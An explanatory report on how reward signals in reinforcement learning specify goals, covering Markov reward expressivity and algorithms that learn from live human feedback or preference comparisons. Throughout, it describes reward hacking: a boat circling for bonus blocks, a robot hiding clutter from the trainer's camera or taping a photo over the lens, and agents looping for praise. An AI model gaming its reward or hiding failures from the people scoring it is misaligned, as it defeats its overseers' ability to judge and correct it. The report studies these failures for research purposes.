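# Unsupervised and live-supervised reward signals in reinforcement learning: what each can and cannot specify

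## What is a reward signal, and when does it specify a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to make actions that lead to high rewards more likely. Engineers have trained game players, robots and language models this way. The stream of rewards is called the reward signal, and in the standard setup it is the only thing that distinguishes good behaviour from bad. A reward is live-supervised if a person watches the agent and scores its behaviour while it is still learning. It is unsupervised if a computer calculates it with no human judgement of the behaviour, for instance from how badly the agent predicted what its camera would show next. The learning algorithm processes both kinds of reward in the same way, but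 they differ greatly in which goals they can specify.

### Agents, policies and value

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states when the agent acts, a reward function and a discount factor. A state contains the information the agent needs for its next decision. In the paper's running example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the state is the latest image on the screen (or the last few), an action is one of the avatar's moves, and the reward comes from the game's score. The score changes so rarely that the game is notoriously hard to learn. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the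 agent got there.

The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 8.1 if it arrives two steps from now and as about 1.2 if it arrives twenty steps from now.

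The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted return the agent expects from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it expects if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards, so Q(s, a) equals the expected reward for that action plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. For example, if a robot in a doorway expects a return of 4 under its policy, and turning left has a value of 5, then turning left has an advantage of 1.

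*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences between policies that the whole reward function produces. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward signal therefore specifies an objective if the behaviour that earns the most reward is the behaviour the objective calls for.

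### What people want, what the signal rewards, what the agent pursues

The intended objective (what the people training the agent want it to do), the objective that the reward signal defines, and the goal that the trained agent ends up pursuing are easily confused. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the first two with a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice's choice of task is separate from the choice of a reward that would convey it to Bob, and the reward function settles only how the task is conveyed. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at DeepMind also distinguish three things, which are the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). Behaviour is not quite the same as a goal, though, because two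 agents with different goals can behave identically in surroundings where both goals lead to the same actions.

A reward signal can differ from what its designer intended. Games come with a score, but Leike, Krueger and colleagues point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not. The objective of such a task exists only in the user's intentions, and the user may understand it only implicitly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this by assuming a true reward, too complex for anyone to write down exactly, and a proxy reward that the agent optimises instead.

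The standard illustration is a boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The designers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which was meant to make learning easier, but the best policy under this reward was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Earning high reward in a way that fails the intended objective is called reward hacking.

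According to *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a proxy must be very close to the true reward to guarantee that improving the proxy never makes the true reward worse. A pair of rewards is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the total on one while lowering the total on the other. The paper shows that, if the agent may choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless. Otherwise, some change of policy raises one total while lowering the other, though training may never find it. If the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist.

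An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting toys in the toy box, and the box is under the window in every training room. The robot may learn to carry toys to windows instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and making the reward more accurate in those rooms would not expose it. Leike and colleagues therefore check separately whether the learned reward matches the user's intentions and whether the policy matches the learned reward.

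### Where the number comes from

A live trainer is the most direct source of reward. In what Zhang and colleagues call evaluative feedback, a person watches the agent perform the task and responds immediately to each decision. A system can also derive the reward from people's reactions, such as a click or a frown, without asking anyone for a score.

People's judgements can also reach the agent through a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward or preference a person would give. When language models are trained from human feedback, people usually compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons and freeze it, and the language model trains against the frozen copy. That reward comes from human judgements, but it isn't live. If training pushes the language model towards a style of answer that nobody judged, the reward model still scores it, and nobody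 can object until someone collects new comparisons. Leike and colleagues proposed something closer to live supervision, in which the user keeps giving feedback and the reward model keeps learning while the agent trains.

A reward can also come from a programmed check, such as a game score, the distance to a target, or a test that runs a piece of code to see whether it works. A person uses judgement to write the check, but nobody judges the behaviour afterwards. A computer can also derive the reward from the agent's own predictions, rewarding the agent for being wrong, right or confident. This report calls a reward unsupervised only if it comes from this last source or from another that uses unlabelled data alone.

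*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, describes a shift from rewards defined by the environment towards learned, human-aligned ones, and attributes it to efforts to avoid reward hacking. The hope that learned rewards will avoid it seems too optimistic, because a learned reward is also a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors as the boat exploited the green blocks.

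### A cleaning robot under three rewards

An invented example shows how much depends on the source of the reward. A household robot works in a cluttered room with a camera on the wall, and its owner wants the room tidy. The robot can tidy the room, which takes twenty minutes, or push the clutter behind the sofa, out of the camera's view, which takes two. It can also watch a television that shows random static, or sit in a dark cupboard.

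The table compares three rewards. Under the trainer's reward, a person who sees only the camera picture gives 10 points, once, when the floor looks clear. Under the prediction-error reward, the robot earns between 0 and 1 each minute, where 0 means it predicted its own sensors perfectly and 1 means it did no better than guessing. The surprise-avoiding reward is the negative of the prediction-error reward. The figures use a γ of 0.9 per minute and assume that the robot has already learned everything there is to learn about its surroundings. They are comparable only within a column, and the highest in each column is in bold.

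| What the robot does | Trainer at the camera (discounted value of the 10 points) | Prediction error (reward per minute) | Avoiding surprise (reward per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies the room | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Pushes clutter out of view | **8.1** | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Watches random static | 0 | **1.0** | −1.0 |
| Sits in a dark cupboard | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Tidying wins nowhere. In the trainer's column it loses because the camera picture is identical in both cases and hiding the clutter is quicker. Without discounting the two would tie at 10, which is hardly better. But this signal does have something to do with tidiness: in a room with no hiding places it would work, and a second camera behind the sofa would repair it here. (If the robot instead taped a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, that would be reward tampering, or earning reward by changing the person, device or data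 that produces it.)

The rewards in the other two columns fail for a different reason. Neither depends on tidiness, so an extra camera would not help. A robot rewarded for prediction error does best in front of the television, because static stays unpredictable however long the robot watches, while toys and furniture become familiar. A robot rewarded for avoiding surprise does best in the cupboard, where nothing happens. Designers can fix the television problem, for example by rewarding improvement in prediction rather than error, but the reward still would not depend on tidiness.

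The table describes only the reward signals, and a robot may not learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. If it never happens to push a toy behind the sofa during training, it may never learn to hide toys, and could end up tidying them even though hiding them would earn more reward.

### A rule that no such reward can express

Suppose the owner has cameras in every corner, a tireless and honest trainer, and unlimited time. Can a reward now express any goal? Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, conjectured that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This reward hypothesis holds in one easy sense. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single deterministic policy there is a reward that makes it optimal. In each state, the action the policy takes gets a reward of 1 and every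 other action gets 0.

This is of limited use because whoever writes such a reward must already know the right action in every state. The reward also may not rank failures sensibly. Skalse and Abate argue that this ranking matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the result depends on how the reward ranks flawed ones. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

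Their main result is a stricter limit that applies as soon as more than one behaviour is acceptable. Suppose the robot works at a conveyor belt where rubbish and recycling arrive in turn, with a left bin and a right bin. The owner does not mind which bin is used for which, as long as the robot never mixes them. The robot has two states (rubbish in hand, recycling in hand) and two actions (left, right), and either policy that takes different actions in the two states is acceptable.

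Let the reward be a for rubbish in the left bin, b for rubbish in the right, c for recycling in the left and d for recycling in the right. The items alternate whatever the robot does, so the value of each policy is a fixed weight w times its reward for rubbish plus a fixed weight v times its reward for recycling:

- rubbish left, recycling right: wa + vd
- rubbish right, recycling left: wb + vc
- everything left: wa + vc
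- everything right: wb + vd

The first two lines have the same sum as the last two, so the two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two are as well. Abel and colleagues prove that this holds for every choice of discount factor and transition probabilities. If two different actions are both optimal in one state, a reward of this kind cannot make the choice between them depend on what the agent does in the other state.

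The argument does not depend on where a, b, c and d come from. They could be a trainer's scores, the outputs of a reward model or prediction errors.

Abel and colleagues looked for other such cases by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether any reward could express each set. They drew 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of these rose as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They also showed that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. This is a problem for anyone who designs a reward before knowing which house the robot will work in. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does.

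### What memory repairs

The problem goes away if the state records which bin the robot used last and the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it uses the other bin. Both ways of sorting then earn the full reward, and both ways of mixing earn almost none. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) cites follow-up work by Abel and others that resolves the two-state case by enlarging the state in this way. The paper also identifies the condition that the rule violates. Reward can depend on the latest experience alone only if putting the same experience before two possible futures never reverses the preference between them. The preference does reverse at the conveyor belt, because recycling belongs on the right after rubbish on the left, and on the left after rubbish on the right.

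Adding history to the state is an old technique. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it, but the state at the time of delivery doesn't show whether anyone had. Their method takes a reward rule written in a formal language about the past and automatically adds the history that the rule requires to the state. They automated this because finding a good addition by hand takes "considerable cleverness", and careless additions make the state space very large. The robot still needs this history when a live trainer remembers it and gives the rewards. If she scores the robot by what it did earlier and the robot keeps no record of it, the same action in the same state will earn different rewards for reasons the robot cannot detect.

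Memory also makes it possible to specify some goals that involve risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that should keep its total reward steady by choosing a high or low reward depending on what it has already received by chance. The agent can do this if it records its past reward.

A single reward maximised in expectation cannot represent a goal that limits an average. Suppose the robot should sort as many items as possible while keeping its expected energy use within a budget. A fast plan exceeds the budget and a slow plan meets it, so the owner prefers the slow one. But if a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot carries out its plan or rests all day, and there is enough rest for both plans to meet the budget on average, the owner prefers the fast one. Expected total reward cannot reproduce this reversal, because the rest days add the same amount to both plans' totals.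 Remembering the past does not help either, since the budget applies to an average over all the ways the day might have gone, and the robot experiences only one of them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes constraints of this sort, which no single reward maximised in expectation can represent, from weightings that change with context, which a designer can build into the state.

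One solution is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies. The two-bin task can then be specified without memory by counting left-bin and right-bin items separately and requiring both counts to be above zero. But somebody must decide how to combine the rewards. Skalse and Abate show that if the combination is anything other than a weighted sum, no single reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies, and a standard algorithm that maximises one total no longer fits the problem.

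## How does an agent learn from a person who rewards it as it acts?

The obvious way to use a live trainer is to give her a button and treat her presses as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Isbell and colleagues did this in 2001 with Cobot, an agent that learned from many users' feedback how to interact with people in an online chat room. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) count Cobot as a partial success but note that it ran into difficulties as users gave less feedback over time.

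People do not always use a reward button in the way the algorithm expects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. The trainers could send Sophie a number between −1 and 1 at any moment, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and Sophie's algorithm treated each one as a reward for what had just happened. But 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which only makes sense as a hint about what to pick up next.

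Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded anyway. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most trainers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Unlike Cobot's users, they gave more feedback as training went on. In interviews, some said this was because they had realised it was helping.

An algorithm's designer has to decide what a trainer's "+1" means. It could be reward, whose total over time the agent should maximize. It could be a judgment of the action that already takes its consequences into account, as in the TAMER algorithm. Or it could mean that the action was better than what the agent usually does, as in the COACH algorithm.

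### Reward to accumulate

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives feedback f and arrives in state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (f + γ × the highest Q in s′)

The learning rate α was 0.3 for Sophie, so each update moved the old estimate 30% of the way towards the new evidence. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest Q. The γ term passes value back to earlier actions, so an action's Q can rise because of the feedback that tends to follow it.

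This rule doesn't account for the delay between an action and the trainer's response to it, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds will have made between 6 and 24 further decisions by then, and plain Q-learning would credit the wrong one. The simplest fix is to apply each score to the action taken a fixed interval earlier.

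A worse problem remains even if the timing is perfect. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends when the agent gets there. This looks like sensible teaching. But consider an agent that is one step away:

- Finishing is worth 1, and then the feedback stops.
- Stepping back and forth for ever is worth −0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − …, which adds up to (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

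At γ = 0.95 the second option is worth 4.6, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 2.1. Each lap yields a net reward of about half a point, and when γ is high enough, the discounted sum of endless laps exceeds the single +1. The agent therefore finishes only if γ is below about 0.82.

The trainer could prevent this loop by punishing a backward step as heavily as she rewards a forward one. But she would have to keep exact track of both, and Thomaz and colleagues' trainers tended towards praise. Lowering the discount factor is not a reliable fix either. Sophie's was 0.75, which is low enough for this trainer. But with a trainer who ignored backward steps instead of punishing them, the loop would be worth γ/(1 − γ²), or 1.7 at γ = 0.75, and the agent would go back and forth again.

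Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. MacGlashan and colleagues cite Knox's 2012 dissertation and a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues as evidence that such cycles often appear when an algorithm treats human feedback as reward. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Ho's group found that people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available, and that an agent taking this feedback as immediate reward had an incentive to stay in states that were worth nothing. Ho and colleagues called their 2019 paper *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

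Engineers make the same mistake when they code reward functions. In a 1998 example cited by Marklund and colleagues, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

### TAMER and the verdict on the action

Knox and Stone's TAMER, first published in 2008, avoids the loop by refusing to add up feedback over time. It learns a model H(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score for an action. In its simplest form, with a separate estimate for every state and action, it works like this:

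1. The agent acts, and the trainer may give a score h.
2. If she does, TAMER moves its prediction part of the way towards her score: H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (h − H(s, a)). If she gives none, nothing changes.
3. In the next state the agent predicts her score for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction.

TAMER chooses actions without a discount factor γ. One step from the goal, it predicts that the person will give +1 for finishing and −0.5 for stepping back, so it finishes.

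Because feedback arrives late, TAMER spreads each score over the recent actions that might have caused it. In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot trials, it divided each score evenly over the window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press. That window holds about 18 decisions, so a single press gives little information about any one of them, and the model needs many presses to learn which decisions the good scores have in common.

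Because TAMER ignores the future, the trainer has to look ahead for it. If she praises only the moment when the agent finds the treasure, TAMER learns nothing about the steps that led there. Knox and Stone later tried planning ahead with the learned scores, but according to MacGlashan and colleagues this needed a model of the environment and special treatment of the way episodes end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both TAMER and Deep TAMER, a 2018 version that uses neural networks to learn from images, as replacements for the task's reward.

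TAMER also assumes that the trainer's score for a given action stays the same, so a reward can discourage the action it was meant to encourage. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a task in which a robot had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with a burst of rapid rewards, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it one ordinary reward, which was smaller than the earlier score, and the robot drove forward.

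For example, if the model predicts 4 for staying and 2 for driving, a single +1 for staying counts as evidence that staying is worth less than 4. The prediction falls towards 1, and once it drops below 2, the robot leaves.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

Researchers already knew that feedback often tapers off during training, but trainers might simply get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish fatigue from a change in how trainers score the agent's behavior.

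Researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" at zero, to praise and treats. The researchers told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

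In fact the dog learned nothing, because the researchers had programmed all three of its walks. In the first two it behaved as badly or as well as the trainer had been told to expect. In the third it always took the detour. All trainers therefore saw the same first step on the third walk, and only the dog's history differed:

| The dog's first two walks | Mean feedback for the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
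|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers praised the step if the dog had been bad and scolded it otherwise. Their feedback to the bad dog differed statistically significantly from their feedback to each of the others, but the difference between the alright and good dogs was not significant. Tiredness cannot explain this, since every trainer had watched the same number of walks.

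The result is strong evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, but weaker evidence for any exact formula. If people scored only improvement over the dog's habits, an alright dog that took its usual detour should have received about zero, but it received −18.3. These trainers had seen what a good dog does and seem to have held the alright dog to that standard too.

### COACH and improvement over current behaviour

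MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a better model of a trainer's feedback than reward is. Suppose three actions in a state have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, its usual value is about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, its usual value is about 3, and the middle action's advantage falls to about −1. The trainer can therefore praise the middle action early and punish it later without contradicting herself. As the agent settles on the best action, that action's advantage shrinks to zero, so she can stop praising it without harm.

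Their algorithm, COACH (short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds on a common design called actor-critic. In that design one component, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, estimates values and reports after each step how much better or worse things went than expected. That report is an estimate of the advantage. COACH removes the critic and puts the trainer in its place:

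1. The agent takes action a in state s, and the trainer gives feedback f.
2. COACH works out how to change the policy's parameters θ so that a becomes more likely in s. This direction is the gradient ∇π(s, a), where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action.
3. It changes the parameters in that direction in proportion to the feedback: θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).

Negative feedback makes the action less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s, stops an action from becoming more likely merely because the agent takes it often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the update follows the slope of the expected return, and the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would improve it.

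The real-time version handles delay in two ways. It first applies each score to the action from d steps earlier instead of the latest one. On a robot with 33-millisecond decisions, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6, or about 0.2 seconds. COACH also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent gradients that fades by a factor λ at every step:

e ← λe + ∇π/π for the action d steps ago, and then θ ← θ + α f e

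With λ at 0.95, an action 0.8 seconds before the press gets about 40% as much credit as an action 0.2 seconds before it. The trainer could also give a special +4 reward that used a λ of 0.9999. At that setting the trace takes nearly four minutes to fade by half, so one press could reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

Traces reintroduce some of the problems of accumulated reward, because every action is now credited with a share of the scores that follow it. If the trainer at the goal gave her +1 and −0.5 by a fixed rule, and the agent made one decision per step, COACH with a λ of 0.95 could favour the loop for the same reason as Q-learning with a γ of 0.95. COACH depends on a trainer who stops praising steps she has come to expect.

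One of COACH's designers tried it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback. He or she taught it five behaviours:

- approach a pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
- hide from the ball
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- drive to the cylinder

COACH learned each of the five behaviours in less than two minutes. For the last one, the trainer used a luring technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer led it to the cylinder with the ball, then gave feedback of +4 to reinforce the whole approach. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the last two. It kept forgetting what it had learned earlier as it learned new things, and it could not reinforce a long stretch of behaviour at once. The only trainer was an expert who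 knew exactly what kind of feedback COACH needed, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well an ordinary owner would do.

### What if the trainer gives a different kind of feedback?

A designer cannot know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the algorithms under three kinds. One-step reward measures only the immediate gain. Policy feedback is 1 if the trainer would have chosen the same action and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback measures how much the action improves on the agent's current behaviour.

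The E-COACH paper identifies a flaw in the original COACH, which has no discount factor, γ. Suppose that going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 at once. Left is better if γ is above 0.6 and right is better if it is below, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left. E-COACH multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and does not decay the eligibility trace. The table combines the paper's proofs with simulated runs on a ten-by-ten grid, with no human trainers.

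| Algorithm | One-step reward | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Proven to find the best policy | Learns the trainer's policy | No proof, but did well on the grid |
| TAMER | Fails, because it ignores the future | Works if it explores enough | No proof, and struggled on the grid |
| COACH | Settles, but can ignore the discount | Settles, with the same flaw | Should converge |
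| E-COACH | Proven to converge | Proven to converge | Proven to converge |

"Converge" is a modest claim here, since the policy may stop at a local optimum. The entries for Q-learning and E-COACH under policy feedback also need a condition, because the argument for both sums a reward of 1 for every correct step forever. If the episode ends at the goal, the rewards end too. One step from the goal, finishing then has a return of 1, while stepping away (reward 0) and back (reward 1) forever has a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²), or 9.7 at γ = 0.95. Shah and colleagues' grid runs do not show this failure, but their proof does not rule it out.

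E-COACH is vulnerable to the loop because its trace does not fade, so it maximises the discounted sum of the trainer's scores, much as Q-learning does. This is harmless when the feedback is the true advantage, because later advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy. Shah and colleagues also note, citing Ho's 2019 study, that people do not typically give one-step reward, the kind of feedback that suits Q-learning best.

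### Comparisons instead of scores

Another way round the problem of shifting scores is to ask only which of two behaviours is better. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for complex tasks by running three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm trains it to earn as much as possible from a reward model.
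2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and a person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model learns to predict these choices and goes back to the agent.

The model assumes that a clip's appeal is the sum R of the rewards in it, and that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). If R₁ exceeds R₂ by one, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The system also allows for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. It trains several reward models and shows the person the clips on which the models' predictions differ most, although selecting clips this way worsened performance on some tasks.

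The delay of a fraction of a second no longer matters, because the person judges a finished clip. People also had less work to do, since they judged less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips.

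Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start and trained the reward model once, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies. A simulated judge with access to the game's true score made the comparisons in these tests, so human inconsistency could not have caused this behavior. A likely cause is that the early clips showed only clumsy play, so no comparison covered what the agent did once it had improved.

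A language model can also receive new comparisons while it trains. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an algorithm that can adjust the model after every batch of 64 choices between answers, though a simulator of human preferences makes those choices.

### Means rewarded as ends

Christiano and colleagues found that robots trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human judges had a similar effect in the driving game Enduro. They tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their judgments did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's score.

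Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how this kind of help can be disastrous. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which is only a means to the terminal goal and where the reward is −1 for each step. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

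With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step. If a well-meaning designer replaces that −1 with a small bonus of +1, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. Staying there is then the best policy under the new reward, even though it is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

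People are likely to give such a bonus because the instrumental goal really is valuable, even though it isn't rewarding. An agent that has reached it has the long wait behind it and the payoff one step ahead. Measured from the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 in this example and the terminal goal 19.8. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

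(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

for some β above 0. They prove that, however small a minimum one sets for β, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the figures above, a β of 0.07 is enough to trap it, while at 0.05 it still goes round.

The standard way of learning from comparisons can produce this mixture by itself. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and choose by the step's reward plus the value of the state where it ends. Given enough comparisons linking all the states, a learner that assumes people considered only the reward will learn the value function and treat it as the reward. In the three-state world, for any ε, the agent is then trapped if M is above a threshold, which is only about 1.01 when ε = 1/100. If people compare longer clips, the learner instead learns a mixture of reward and value.

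Something like this happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top rung (Ibarz et al., 2018). Climbing the ladder is progress that the agent can repeat, while finishing the level would have ended the reward.

The trap occurs only when the agent can linger at a valuable stepping stone and can rarely reach the real goal. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorems only for the three-state world, and the conditions will be less clear-cut in a messy environment. Still, the trainer who gave +1 for each step towards the goal created exactly the conditions for the trap.

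*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible repair that Van Roy and Marklund proposed in 2024. Suppose a grid has treasure in one corner and a person compares two clips, neither of which reaches it. People prefer the clip that gets closer, but the standard model predicts that they will be indifferent. The repair scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns rewards and values as two separate functions. The agent then maximises only the rewards. It is not yet known whether the two functions can be separated well enough, since even a little mixing does damage.

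One could also interpret people's choices as judgements of an action's advantage relative to the best possible behaviour. On that scale a correct action scores exactly 0 and every mistake scores below 0, so an agent cannot accumulate positive reward by repeating a loop of actions. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others (2024) confirmed that this reward preserves the best policies, but that agents performed poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward was only approximate. A small upward error is enough to make a loop's total reward positive again.

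### GUIDE and its successors

Recent systems have returned to scoring in real time. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Most earlier studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the system's designers. Each trainer watched an agent for ten minutes and hovered a mouse over a scale to show how well the agent was doing, which gave a score between −1 and 1 at every step. The three games were bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and catching a hider in a maze. The system shifted all scores back by a fixed 2 seconds in bowling and 1 second in the mazes, which the researchers chose by trying the games themselves.

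GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the game's own reward and maximises the discounted total, with γ at 0.99. In both maze games, the game's own reward is −1 for each step and 10 for success. Since the trainer's score cannot exceed 1, no step short of the goal can earn more than 0 in total, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles, which a discount factor this high might otherwise encourage. The programmed reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for each step therefore specify part of the task.

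While the trainer scores the agent, a neural network learns to imitate her, and it then scores the agent for another ten minutes after she leaves. In the mazes, GUIDE raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same algorithm without a trainer, and on average across all 50 trainers it beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. The second comparison is not quite a fair test of how to interpret feedback, because the Deep TAMER agents learned from the trainers' scores alone. The methods performed about equally in bowling.

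People who did better on tests of spatial reasoning trained better agents. People with quick reflexes got better results in hide-and-seek, probably because quick scores lined up better with the actions they were meant for.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the data from the same 50 trainers and found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times, especially in the mazes. They suggest that trainers reward exploring early on and later expect results. This explanation would fit the virtual-dog experiment, though lapses of attention could also contribute.

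One method assumes that a trainer's standards stay constant for 5 seconds. Each 5-second window contains ten scored clips, and the method compares every pair of them, which gives 45 comparisons. Two scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. A reward model trained on these comparisons guides the agent after the trainer has left.

With the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, this beat GUIDE in all three games, but with all 50 it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each comparison, and the agents trained on the result did best throughout. In both mazes they beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. The voting happens after the live sessions, so it makes better use of recorded feedback but does not help a single trainer teach her own robot during a session.

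It is also unclear who should decide when feedback happens. For robots that work alongside people, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares ratings that the system requests at a fixed rate with ratings that the user volunteers. Good-or-bad ratings take little effort to give, but the robot needs more of them.

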